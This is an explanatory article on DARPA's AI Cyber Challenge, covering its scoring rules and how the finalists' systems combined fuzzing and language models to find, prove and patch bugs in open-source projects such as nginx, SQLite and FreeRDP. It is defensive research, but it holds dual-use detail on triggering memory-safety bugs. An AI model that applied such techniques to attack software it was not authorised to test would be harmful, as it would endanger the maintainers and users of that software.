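# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and what it showed about autonomous vulnerability discovery

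## What the competition was and the ideas it rests on

The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, was a US government competition that ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), programs that find software vulnerabilities, prove that they exist and repair them without human involvement. The organisers added bugs to copies of well-known open-source programs and gave the copies to the systems. Official texts call these added bugs "synthetic" vulnerabilities. A bug that was already in the software is a real vulnerability, or a zero-day if its maintainers did not know about it.

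The organisers knew how many bugs they had planted, so they could count the ones a system missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. But a bug written for a contest may be easier to find than one that has survived years of testing, and much of the argument about what AIxCC proved depends on how large that difference is.

### Who ran it, and why open source

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, led the contest. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) announced it on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, with almost $20 million in prizes and a further $7 million for small businesses to compete. In March 2024, ARPA-H, DARPA's health counterpart, joined and committed another $20 million, partly for prizes and partly for getting the resulting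 tools into hospitals and medical devices (DARPA, 2024). Total prize money came to $29.5 million.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their language models, and Microsoft supplied credits for its Azure cloud at the semifinal stage. The Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, advised on how to make the challenges realistic.

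In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), programme manager Andrew Carney says the competition used open-source software because critical infrastructure runs on code that volunteers write and maintain, partly on donations, while states and ordinary criminals attack it constantly. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H also explains there that hospitals have many kinds of device that must work around the clock, and that a delay of minutes can harm a patient. Open-source software was also practical because the organisers could give the code to competitors and publish everything afterwards.

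Carney also considered fixing bugs a higher priority than finding them. He argued that plenty of people already worked on finding bugs automatically, but that fixing them had not kept pace. The contest therefore rewarded teams more for patching a bug than for finding one.

### One bug from start to finish

A small invented example shows most of the ideas that the contest depends on. Suppose a C program reads music files, and the first byte of each file gives the length of the song's title:

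```c
void read_title(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char title[16];
    if (size == 0) return;
    size_t n = data[0];            /* length of the title */
    if (n > size - 1) return;      /* file too short */
    memcpy(title, data + 1, n);    /* copy n bytes into title */
    /* ... display the title ... */
}
```

The buffer `title` has room for 16 bytes, but a single byte can hold any number up to 255, and the code never compares `n` with 16. A file with a 40-byte title makes the program write 24 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is next to it in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and C does not check for it. The neighbouring memory often includes the address where the program will continue once the function ends, so an attacker who chooses those 24 bytes can sometimes make the program run the attacker's own code.

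To test `read_title` by machine, somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of a larger codebase:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_title(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer then calls the harness repeatedly with inputs it generates. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual of a widely used fuzzer, explains how this works better than blind guessing. The fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs and alters them at random. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. The manual's toy function crashes only on the three characters "HI!", which a blind guess would hit about once in 16.8 million tries. But each correct character opens a new branch of the code, so the fuzzer can find them one at a time. The manual's log shows its last progress at input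 1,832, just before the crash. The overflow in `read_title` is even easier to trigger, because any first byte above 16 will do if enough bytes follow it.

But a 17-byte title might overwrite a byte that nothing uses, and the program would carry on normally. So testers compile the program with a sanitizer, a check that stops it and reports the error as soon as it does something unsafe. An earlier edition of LLVM's *libFuzzer* recommends switching on at least one. AddressSanitizer surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and checks every access. For our example, it would give a report like the one at the end of a sample run in the Android documentation, which includes "stack-buffer-overflow", the size of the bad write, and the chain of function calls that led to it. Java checks array bounds itself, so sanitizers for Java look mostly for other problems, such as an input that makes the program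 run an attacker's command.

The input that triggered the report is now a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Anyone can confirm that the bug exists by running that input through the harness again and seeing the same failure.

The repair takes one line, `if (n > sizeof title) return;`, placed before the copy. To check it, a system rebuilds the program, confirms that the PoV no longer causes a failure, and runs the project's ordinary tests. A bad patch can pass these checks. A line that rejects only titles of exactly 40 bytes would stop this PoV but leave the overflow in place for 41. Deleting the copy would also stop the crash, and if no test covers titles, the project's tests would still pass. Both are semantically incorrect patches, which pass every automatic check but leave the defect in place or change what the program should do.

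Google's OSS-Fuzz service already does the fuzzing part of this for free, running continuously on important open-source projects. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) reports that it has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. For each project, OSS-Fuzz keeps harnesses and build instructions that enable sanitizers. It does not patch vulnerabilities, and it can find only those that are in code a harness reaches and that random changes to the input happen to trigger.

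### Reading the code instead of running it

Static analysis looks for bugs in source code without running it. A static analyser could flag the `memcpy` line above because a length from an untrusted file controls a copy into a fixed-size buffer. It needs no harness and doesn't have to find an input that triggers the bug. It also raises many false alarms. If the calling function already rejected long titles, the analyser would give the same warning even though there was no bug. Analysers commonly write their warnings in a standard format called SARIF, and one task in the final was to judge whether a SARIF report was correct.

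Large language models can create inputs that random changes would rarely produce. Suppose the music file also had to carry a valid checksum, a number computed from all its other bytes. Random changes would nearly always break the checksum, and the program would reject the file before reaching `read_title`. LLVM's manual lists checksums among the things that make code hard to fuzz. Given the source, a language model can work out the format and write a short script that produces a well-formed file with a 40-byte title. It can also draft the patch.

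*Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, by the eventual winner, Team Atlanta, describes language models as "high-level" static analysis tools. They can approach questions that span many functions, which are difficult for traditional tools, by explaining what the code does. The team admits that they also make things up and struggle with very large codebases. These weaknesses matter less in bug-finding, where a wrong guess costs only the money spent on it, because the system can run the proposed input through the harness and check whether the sanitizer reports an error. There is no equally clear test for whether a patch is correct.

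The older tools were still useful. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, told The Record that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go" (*AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*).

### The forerunner of 2016

DARPA had run a similar competition before, without language models. Its Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) asked teams to build systems that could find, exploit and patch flaws in binaries, which are compiled programs without their source code. More than 100 teams took part, according to DARPA's *CGC*. At the 2015 qualifier, 28 teams had 24 hours to work through 131 binaries and together found flaws in at least 99, according to LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge?* (2016).

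The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the purpose. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) notes that it had no signals, shared memory or threads. It offered seven system calls, the requests a program can make of its operating system, while ordinary Linux has hundreds. This made the programs far easier to analyse automatically. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) describes the design as excellent for reverse engineering contests but less useful for general computing.

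Seven systems competed in the final in August 2016, each defending its own programs while looking for vulnerabilities in its rivals' programs. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million and an invitation to play against human hackers at that year's DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacking conference that later hosted both AIxCC events. Mike Walker, the programme's manager, said it would be shocking if Mayhem finished anywhere but last there (DARPA, 2016).

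Some of the same people competed in AIxCC. Shellphish, the Santa Barbara group whose system finished third in 2016, reached the final again, and Tyler Nighswander of the finalist Theori had been on Mayhem's team. This time they were given ordinary software with its source code, running on ordinary systems, and had no opponents to attack.

### The 2024 semifinal

Forty-two teams entered AIxCC. In August 2024 the organisers ran nearly 40 systems on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, the database engine SQLite, the build server Jenkins and Apache Tika, a Java library that extracts text from documents. They had injected vulnerabilities into each project and hidden them in its commit history, the record of changes to its code. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, a system had to trigger the bug, identify the change that introduced it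 and repair it.

DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of the injected vulnerabilities and patched 15, 11 in C and four in Java. Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the total as 59, so the systems found 37% and patched 25%. The slides show that the 25% is a share of all 59, although DARPA's 2025 announcement describes it as a share of the vulnerabilities identified. The systems produced working patches for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities they found, so finding vulnerabilities was harder than patching them, at least under the semifinal's rules.

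Seven teams advanced to the final and received $2 million each: 42-b3yond-6ug, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Lacrosse, Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits. To take the money, they had to agree to publish their systems as open source after the final.

Atlantis, built by Team Atlanta (a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH), found a real vulnerability in SQLite that the organisers had not planted. The faulty code sets up a type of text search and expects each option to be a name followed by a value. If a user writes `tokenize='trigram case_sensitive'`, which gives a name but no value, the code looks for the value one place past the end of the list, finds a null pointer there, and crashes when it tries to follow it. *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024) reported the bug to SQLite's developers on 6 August, and they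 committed a fix the same day.

Team Atlanta gave two off-the-shelf models the crash details and the faulty function, with a plain prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patch guarded against the null pointer but didn't fix the read past the end of the list. GPT-4o's patch added the missing check for only one of the two affected options. Atlantis, which drafts a patch, tests it and revises it, took about 15 minutes to produce one that covered both. The human fix initially added needless checks to two neighbouring functions, and the developers later removed those checks.

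The bug crashes the program when a user types a malformed command. It earned no points, and the team acknowledges that human researchers might consider it trivial. Nearly 40 systems working on five large projects found only this one real bug, which is weak evidence for autonomous discovery. However, Google Project Zero (2024) credits the bug as the reason for trying Google's own AI agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite, where the agent found an exploitable memory flaw before the flaw reached an official release.

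*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), the fullest study of the competition, criticises the semifinal's design because a system could score a patch only for a bug that it had proved with its own PoV. A team that was good at repairing bugs but poor at finding them therefore had little chance to show its skill, and the 25% probably understates how well the systems could patch. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's PoVs.

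The other fault was that each project had its own set-up, so teams did a lot of engineering just to get their systems to run on it. For the final, the organisers switched to projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, which standardises harnesses and builds. This saved work, but it also meant that Google's fuzzers had already tested many of the host programs. The organisers did add some projects to OSS-Fuzz specially.

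DARPA announced the results of the final at DEF CON in August 2025. Team Atlanta came first and won $4 million, Trail of Bits came second and won $3 million, and Theori came third and won $1.5 million. Four of the seven finalists released their systems as open source that day, and the other three had released theirs by late September.

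## How the final was run and scored

The systems competed weeks before DARPA announced the results. The only scored round was under way by 2 July, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025). It lasted 142.7 hours, or nearly six days, and had seven phases. In each phase the organisers released a batch of challenges, and a system could have up to eight open at once.

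Kim and colleagues report that systems had 12 hours for each full-scan challenge, where the bug could be anywhere in the codebase, and six hours for each delta-scan challenge, where the bug had to come from one given code change.

### Challenges, budgets and isolation

The final had 53 challenges, five of which came without harnesses and carried no points. Zhang and colleagues, who include organisers and members of finalist teams, list 16 full-scan and 32 delta-scan challenges among the other 48. The scored challenges came from 24 OSS-Fuzz projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project was libexif, which reads the data that cameras store inside photographs and has 16,000 lines of code. The largest was Wireshark, a network traffic analyser with 4.9 million lines.

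The organisers injected 63 vulnerabilities, 33 in full-scan challenges and 30 in delta-scan challenges. Some challenges had none, so systems could score in them only by finding real bugs. Delta-scan challenges narrowed the search from the whole program to a code change. The changes that carried an injected bug were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, and one in Wireshark was 354 lines.

Each team could spend $85,000 on Azure cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, a total of about $2,500 per challenge. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), anything a system submitted after exceeding either budget earned nothing.

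When the round opened, the organisers revoked the teams' access to their cloud accounts, so nobody could restart a stalled component or correct a setting. The systems could reach the competition's server, approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build the challenges, but not the rest of the internet. Teams could also use models they had trained themselves if these ran in Azure and the organisers had approved them a week ahead. The rules banned comparing the challenge code with the public original, which would have exposed the injected bugs.

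Three unscored rounds served as rehearsals, growing from two challenges in April to 30 in June. They exposed faults that small tests had missed. lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls in *Two-year Recap* that some of the team's fuzzers stopped halfway through the first rehearsal because their collection of test inputs had grown too large to compress and unpack. In the second, the team's system hit model providers' limits on the rate of requests.

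### What counted as a vulnerability

DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. To prove it had found one, a system had to submit an input that reproducibly caused the crash. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, which helped with bugs that don't cause a crash on the first run. One injected bug in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines, caused a crash only on the second run.

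Unlike the semifinal, which required a crash reported by a sanitizer, the final could also count an input that made the program run out of memory or exceed a time limit. The fault had to be in the program, not just in the harness. In a delta-scan challenge, the input also had to cause no failure in the old version of the code, although the faulty line itself could be old. For example, if a change enabled a feature that already contained a bug, the bug counted because it had been unreachable before.

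This definition let the organisers check thousands of submissions by machine with little room for dispute. It also excluded every flaw that leaves a program running normally, such as a login check that accepts the wrong user, a server that sends one customer's records to another, or encryption that uses a guessable key. Bugs that depend on the exact timing of two operations may cause crashes too rarely to reproduce. Systems also couldn't score for a serious memory error in code that no harness reached.

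The restriction was looser in Java than in C because Java sanitizers mostly detect problems other than memory errors. The injected Java bugs included some that let an attacker run commands and others, called path traversal bugs, that let an attacker use a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder.

The definition also let in bugs that a maintainer might not regard as security problems. A system did not have to show that an attacker could gain anything from a crash, whereas systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had to exploit the flaws they found. Systems in the final also did not have to show that the input could reach the faulty code in ordinary use. In the music-file example, a harness that calls `read_title` directly would crash on a long title even if the real player always rejected long titles first. A count of vulnerabilities from the final is therefore a count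 of reproducible crashes with separate causes, and some of those crashes may have been harmless in practice.

### Points for each submission

Systems could score with four kinds of submission: a PoV, a patch, a judgement on a SARIF report, and a bundle. The first three lost value with time, according to a multiplier that the guide calls τ (tau):

τ = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × length of the window)

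Scores depended on a time multiplier, τ, which started at 1 and fell steadily to 0.5 at the deadline. It began falling at the start of the challenge for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and patches, and when the organisers sent the report for SARIF judgements. A PoV earned 2τ points, a patch 6τ and a correct SARIF judgement τ.

Zhang and colleagues say the weights reflect how useful each submission would be to a developer. A patch fixes the problem, while a PoV only demonstrates it. Judging a report is useful but partly subjective, so it earned the fewest points. It also played a small part in the final, which had only 13 reports. Eight of them were correct, so a system that answered "correct" every time would have been right on eight of the 13.

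A bundle told the organisers which submissions concerned the same vulnerability. Its value was

0.5 × (PoV value + patch value) + b

when it contained both a PoV and a patch. The bonus b was 3 if the bundle also correctly included a SARIF report from the organisers, and otherwise zero. A report paired with only a patch earned 2 points, and with only a PoV, 1 point.

If any pairing was wrong, the bundle's value became negative. Zhang and colleagues give the possible range as −7 to 7, but the guide's formula sets b to zero in a wrong bundle, which limits the direct loss to 4 points.

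Suppose a system is working on a 12-hour challenge without a SARIF report. After three hours, with 75% of the time left, τ is 0.875 and the system submits a PoV worth 1.75 points. After six hours, τ is 0.75 and it submits a patch worth 4.5 points. It then bundles the two correctly and earns another 3.125 points, half their sum, for a total of 9.375.

A system could earn at most 12 points for one vulnerability, or 16 if there was a SARIF report about it. Only 2 of these points came directly from finding and proving the bug, though the PoV also made the usual bundle possible. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) calls PoVs the foundation of the scoring system because they show that somebody can trigger the vulnerability. A system that instantly found, patched and bundled every injected bug and judged all 13 reports correctly would have scored 793 points, plus any for real bugs. Because repair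 weighed so heavily, two systems that found the same bugs could finish far apart, so the total score alone is a poor measure of discovery.

### The price of being wrong

The organisers multiplied each system's points on a challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of submissions that are accurate, excluding any that count as neither accurate nor inaccurate. In the example, the PoV, the patch and the bundle are all accurate, so r is 1 and the system keeps its 9.375 points. If it also submitted two patches that failed to fix any bug, r would be 3/5, or 0.6. The multiplier would be 0.9744 and the score 9.135.

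The table continues the example with more failed patches.

| Failed patches | r | Multiplier | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 9.375 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 9.338 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.974 | 9.135 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.847 | 7.944 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.650 | 6.093 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.428 | 4.015 |

The penalty for a false submission was much smaller than Kim and colleagues suggest when they write that any such submission significantly lowered the score. The first failed patch in the example lowers the score by less than 0.04 points, while a successful patch for another bug at the halfway mark would add 4.5. A patch with a 1% chance of success was therefore worth submitting. Each further failure lowered the score by more, but even after several, a chance of about 9% would have been enough. The penalty also rose with the number of points already at stake. On a challenge where a system never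 scored, wrong submissions had no effect on its score, because the organisers calculated the multiplier separately for each challenge.

The light penalty for inaccurate submissions suited a research contest, where the organisers wanted teams to try risky techniques, but it is a less realistic model of what maintainers will tolerate. A team that submitted three useful entries and five useless patches would keep about 85% of the points for the three. A volunteer maintainer who received the same set would probably value it at less than that.

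### How the organisers tested patches

Unlike in the semifinal, a patch could score even if the system had never proved that the bug existed. The organisers applied the patch, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests, which included the project's public tests and could include extra ones the organisers had written. A system could change only C or Java source code and could not change the harness or the tests.

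After the deadline, the organisers gathered the PoVs for each vulnerability from all seven teams and the challenge developers. A patch had to stop all of them. This rule catches many narrow repairs that pass a system's own checks. In the music-file example, the patch that rejects only 40-byte titles would fail if another team submitted a PoV with a 41-byte title.

A patch faced a stricter test when more teams had found the bug. In the guide's invented example, four teams and the organisers produce ten PoVs for four vulnerabilities. Five of the PoVs are for the first vulnerability, and a patch for it must stop all five. The fourth vulnerability has one PoV, from a single team, so a patch only has to stop that input and pass the functional tests. Patches for real bugs were especially likely to face a weak test, because the organisers had often prepared no PoV of their own for those bugs.

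After the round, the organisers also decided which PoVs exposed the same vulnerability, partly by comparing the crashes and partly by checking the PoVs against patches they had written themselves. The number of vulnerabilities therefore depended to some extent on how they sorted crashes. DARPA has since released the scoring software and the challenges in its *Open Source Archive*, so outsiders can examine how the organisers calculated the results.

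### Duplicates

Extra PoVs for the same bug didn't lower a system's accuracy, because they made the patch tests stronger. But only the last PoV earned points, based on when it was submitted. If the system in the example had sent a second PoV for the same bug with 25% of the time left, its PoV points would have fallen from 1.75 to 1.25.

Duplicate patches counted as inaccurate. The organisers selected a small set of each system's patches that covered the bugs it had fixed, and the rest lowered r. In the simplest case, they selected the last patch for each bug. A system could therefore replace a weak patch with a better one, but it lost some time value and some accuracy.

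A patch that failed only the functional tests earned no points but didn't affect accuracy. According to the guide, this was because developers normally revise patches after automatic tests reject them, and because a system might not have been able to run those tests itself.

The selection also favoured patches that fixed one bug over patches that fixed several. The project shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, contained five injected overflows of the same kind in one large function. A single patch that fixed all five, which a maintainer might well prefer, could earn at most 6 points, whereas five separate patches could earn 30.

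DARPA published the final version of these rules on 6 June, a day after the last rehearsal opened. lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug then added two components to filter out duplicate patches, so close to the deadline that testing them was "a nightmare". The final therefore also measured, to some degree, how well each team adapted to late rules.

### What the rules rewarded and what they left out

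Under these rules, it mattered more that a system kept running, covered many challenges and produced a patch for each crash than that it worked fast. In a full-scan challenge, an hour's delay lowered a patch's score by only a quarter of a point out of 6, so spending some time checking a patch before submitting it was usually worthwhile. A breakdown was much worse, because a system that stopped on the second day missed every later challenge. lkmidas says that 42-b3yond-6ug chose simple, stable methods over new ones for this reason, although many of its researchers wanted to try something more original.

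All vulnerabilities were worth the same number of points, apart from the time multiplier. An overflow that lets an attacker take over a machine earned no more than a crash that only stops a program, and a bug that basic fuzzing finds in minutes earned as much as one that takes hours of reasoning. Spending less than the budget did not improve a system's score. DARPA planned to recognise qualities such as efficient use of resources, but only with honours that did not affect the ranking.

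The final also did not score harness writing, although it is one of the main obstacles to testing new software. Systems could try it on the five challenges without harnesses, but these had no separate budget, so a team that worked seriously on them would have spent money it could have used to score elsewhere. The scored part of the final therefore shows what the systems could do after somebody had already chosen the entry points and prepared the program for fuzzing.

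The scoring formula had no term for whether a patch was semantically correct, so any patch that stopped the known PoVs and passed the functional tests could earn full marks. The rules did forbid obvious tricks, such as eliminating a double free (releasing the same memory twice) by removing every instruction that releases memory. The organisers also reviewed patches by hand after the round, but the guide mentions only a review of "quality and integrity" and does not specify how thorough it would be or what standard a patch had to meet.

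## How the seven systems find, prove and patch vulnerabilities

All seven finalists used language models to write patches. To find vulnerabilities, some teams used the models to support a fuzzer, while others built much of the search around them. The systems were Atlantis (by Team Atlanta), Buttercup (Trail of Bits), RoboDuck (Theori), FuzzingBrain (all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain), Artiphishell (Shellphish), BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) and Lacrosse (a team of the same name).

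Zhang and colleagues read the code each team submitted and described two discovery pipelines. One is ordinary fuzzing with extra help, and in the other, a model picks out suspicious code and then writes an input intended to make it fail. Five systems had both pipelines, while BugBuster and Lacrosse depended on fuzzers for their PoVs.

A bug in a practice version of nginx shows how the two work. A code change added support for a request header called `Black-List`, which lists internet addresses to block. The new function copies each address into a 16-character buffer without checking the address's length, the same mistake as in the music-file example. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) includes RoboDuck's report on this bug. The teams' methods make it easy to reconstruct how a fuzzer would find it.

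### Fuzzing with help from a model

Nginx calls the faulty function only if a web request contains the `Black-List` header, which random changes to a request will rarely produce. Models mostly helped fuzzers with obstacles of this sort.

Before the competition, five teams collected sample inputs from public sources and worked out which harnesses they suited. lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug collected inputs that had triggered publicly known vulnerabilities and sorted them by file type. If BugBuster had no samples for a project, a small agent (a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads the results) examined the harness and chose a file type. For nginx, such a collection would include many valid web requests, but none with the new header.

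Every system except FuzzingBrain also had a model write new inputs. The model read the harness and the code behind it to work out the input format. In most systems, it then wrote a Python script to generate the inputs. A script can calculate lengths and checksums that a model would often get wrong if it wrote the bytes itself. A model that had read nginx's header code would probably include `Black-List` in some of its requests.

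A dictionary, which takes fewer resources, is a list of strings that the fuzzer can insert whole, so that it can produce `Black-List` with one lucky change instead of ten. Atlantis used models to generate dictionary entries as it ran, while Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse extracted them with conventional tools. A grammar describes what a well-formed input looks like, so that the fuzzer's changes keep the input valid. Artiphishell's "Grammar Guy" component used a model to write grammars and revise them according to which code the fuzzer had not yet reached. Trail of Bits reports that this took a sizeable part of Shellphish's model budget.

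When fuzzers still got stuck, Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell gave a model the coverage data, which records which parts of the program have run, and had it write an input to reach a part that had not. According to Theori (2025), RoboDuck's agent commonly reached new code even when the fuzzer had stopped making progress from a large set of samples.

Once a request contains the header, the fuzzer can trigger the bug on its own. It randomly changes the address until it is longer than 16 characters, and AddressSanitizer then stops the program.

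Three of the university-led teams also changed the fuzzers. Atlantis and BugBuster included directed fuzzing, which steers the search towards chosen functions, such as those changed in a delta scan. For Java, Atlantis steered towards calls that are often dangerous, such as those that build database queries. It was also the only system with concolic execution, which runs the program on an actual input, records each branch condition as an equation, and solves for an input that would take the other branch.

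Artiphishell added a model that annotates the code with values for the fuzzer to watch. Ordinary fuzzers group the number of times a piece of code runs into rough ranges, such as eight to 15. They therefore can't distinguish copying nine characters from copying 14, or detect that the input is getting closer to the end of the buffer. An annotation on the buffer position could let the fuzzer detect that progress.

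### Models that search the code themselves

In a delta-scan challenge, the code change narrows the search. RoboDuck ran two agents on each change, one with the full text and one without the parts that the compiler ignores. For every suspected bug, the agent had to name the function and file, describe the mistake and state the conditions under which an input would trigger it. Theori asked for the conditions mainly so that the model would consider whether a harness could reach the bug, which reduced false alarms. In an example from nginx, the agent's report identifies a missing length check and the kind of request that would expose it. The agent also reported the two other bugs in that change and raised no false alarms, though Theori chose which example to publish.

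A full-scan challenge is much harder because the model can't read everything closely. FuzzingBrain used static analysis to list the functions a harness could reach, which typically reduced thousands of candidates to a workable number, and then asked models to rank them. RoboDuck searched more broadly by running Infer, a conventional static analyser, and also having models read the code, either one function at a time or several whole files together. Infer tends to report operations it can't prove safe, and Theori estimates that about 99.9% of these reports were false positives for RoboDuck's purposes.

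So RoboDuck needed a cheap filter, a model that labeled each report "likely" or "unlikely". The system turned the probabilities of the two words into a score between 0 and 1, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per report. The top 20% went to an agent that could browse the code, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the two steps would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent. A team's model budget averaged about $1,000 per challenge, so even the filtered list could use up a challenge's share. Theori also set a spending cap for each task.

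Artiphishell and Lacrosse filtered candidates by weighted votes among several tools and models. Buttercup's agent chose targets while writing inputs, without a separate list of candidates.

The next step is to turn a suspected vulnerability into a PoV. FuzzingBrain's basic method is a simple loop, which *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The model receives the code change, the harness and advice about the errors that the sanitizer detects, and it returns a Python script that writes an input file. The system runs that file through the harness. If nothing crashes, the model gets the program's output and a list of the functions and branches that ran, and it tries again. After five failures, the system moves on to the next of five models. A more advanced version produces five inputs on each attempt.

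The prompt in this loop states as fact that the change introduces a vulnerability. That was usually true in the contest but would be false for most changes in ordinary development. The harness would still rule out false PoVs, but the search could waste a lot of money. One of the team's rankings for Java also checked for deliberately harmful code such as backdoors, which makes more sense for injected bugs than for accidental ones.

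RoboDuck divided the work among several agents. One wrote an encoder, a Python function that puts meaningful values such as a username into the format the harness expects. Others answered questions about the source code or used a debugger to find out why an attempt had failed. The main agent saw only their answers, which kept irrelevant text out of its context (the limited text a model can take into account). Theori also gave the agents tools that returned only one definition, a list of references or about 50 lines of a file, because an agent with an ordinary command line might search the Linux source for "main" and get back nine megabytes of text.

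Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes one such search in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program. Infer had produced only a warning of a possible integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for its variable. The agent's early inputs never reached the suspicious function. The debugging agent found that the program was rejecting them because they lacked an identifier the protocol requires, and suggested a correction. The PoV took about 40 minutes to produce and cost $4.25 in model use.

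FreeRDP's developers had already fixed this bug, but only after the organisers had copied the code and the model's training data had ended. Theori's fuzzing had never exposed it, despite many hours on many cores. Theori says RoboDuck spotted the bug in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it, so the trace shows what the method can do on a good run rather than how often it works.

### How the pipelines feed each other

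Suppose a model's first attempt to crash nginx has the right header but an address of only 12 characters. The request doesn't cause a crash, but it reaches the faulty function, so a fuzzer that starts from it only has to make the address longer.

All five systems with both pipelines passed inputs, including failed ones, to their fuzzers in this way. Theori's fuzzer sometimes crashed the program before the agent that had supplied the input could. FuzzingBrain's models produced so many failed inputs that the system deleted any older than ten minutes.

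Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also gave the models coverage data showing which code the fuzzers had reached. They split writing a PoV into two tasks: reaching the suspicious line and then making it fail. If a fuzzer's input had already reached the line without causing a crash, the system could give that input to an agent that worked only on the second task.

When a pipeline produced a crash, the system had to decide whether it was new. Most systems compared where crashes occurred or the chains of function calls behind them. FuzzingBrain also asked three models whether two crashes had the same cause and took the majority answer. 42-b3yond-6ug tried using a model, then the organisers' method of matching function calls, but both merged separate bugs, so it went back to comparing the location and type of error. The rules penalised duplicate PoVs only lightly, so all seven systems immediately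 submitted anything that looked new.

### From a crash to a patch

To patch a vulnerability, the systems looked for the cause of the crash, generated a patch and tested it. If the patch failed, they repeated the process using the error messages. They then removed duplicates and submitted the rest.

The cause of the nginx overflow is easy to find because the sanitizer report points to the function with the missing check. One of the other bugs in that change is harder to trace. The code that removes an address from the list frees its memory but leaves a pointer to it, and the crash happens during a later request, in a different function. A patch where the crash happens might hide the symptom without fixing the pointer.

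For this reason, Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell analysed the root cause as a separate step before writing any code. Buttercup gave the model up to 15 inputs that triggered the same bug, to help it identify what they had in common. Artiphishell also had a method that used no language model and instead combined evidence from static analysis, crash reports and fuzzing to rank the functions most likely to be at fault.

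To write a patch, FuzzingBrain's models rewrote whole functions, and an ordinary tool then worked out which lines had changed. RoboDuck's models wrote the line changes directly. Models often get line numbers wrong when they do this, so RoboDuck searched for the place where each change fitted best. In one nginx run, repeated code made several places fit equally well, and the model succeeded only after it split the patch into four.

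All seven systems checked that the patched program compiled and that the PoV no longer crashed it. All but BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. Rebuilding the program took the most time. Team Atlanta reports that checking one patch for nginx could take more than ten minutes, which limited how many patching agents it could run. Most systems therefore tested with only some of their PoVs while developing a patch, and several tested again with a larger set before submitting. Artiphishell also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for a way around the fix.

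Duplicate patches counted as inaccurate, so four systems (Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster) calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every PoV they had. BugBuster tested patches against each other's bugs. If the patch for crash A also stopped crash B, and the patch for B stopped A, it treated the two as one bug and submitted only one patch.

Atlantis and Buttercup recalculated the set whenever a new PoV appeared and submitted immediately. Artiphishell waited at least an hour to see what else would turn up, and lost half a point out of six in a delta-scan challenge by doing so. BugBuster's "super patches" avoided duplicates by fixing several bugs at once. The final rules favoured separate patches, although Trail of Bits admired the super patches and thought they turned the accuracy penalty into an advantage.

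Buttercup also tested new PoVs against existing patches and submitted those that might break other teams' patches. The rules allowed this, and it probably made the contest's patch tests a little stricter.

### Patching without a PoV

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also patched bugs that they suspected but had not triggered. Some bugs are plain to see in the code and hard to reach with an input. In one practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in scrambled code in FreeRDP, and their notes describe it as difficult to demonstrate but relatively easy to patch. (RoboDuck triggered it without much trouble.)

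Patching without a PoV is risky because the system has no proof that the bug exists and no direct test of whether the patch stops it. FuzzingBrain did this in full-scan challenges, but only once half the time had passed without a PoV. It took the five functions that its models rated most suspicious, told a model that the bug was in one or more of them and asked for a fix. The only test specific to such a patch was a short run of the fuzzer on the patched program, lasting 60 seconds according to Sheng and colleagues and 25 seconds in the code that Zhang and colleagues examined. The search had already failed for hours on the unpatched program, so finding nothing in another minute or less is almost no evidence that the patch works.

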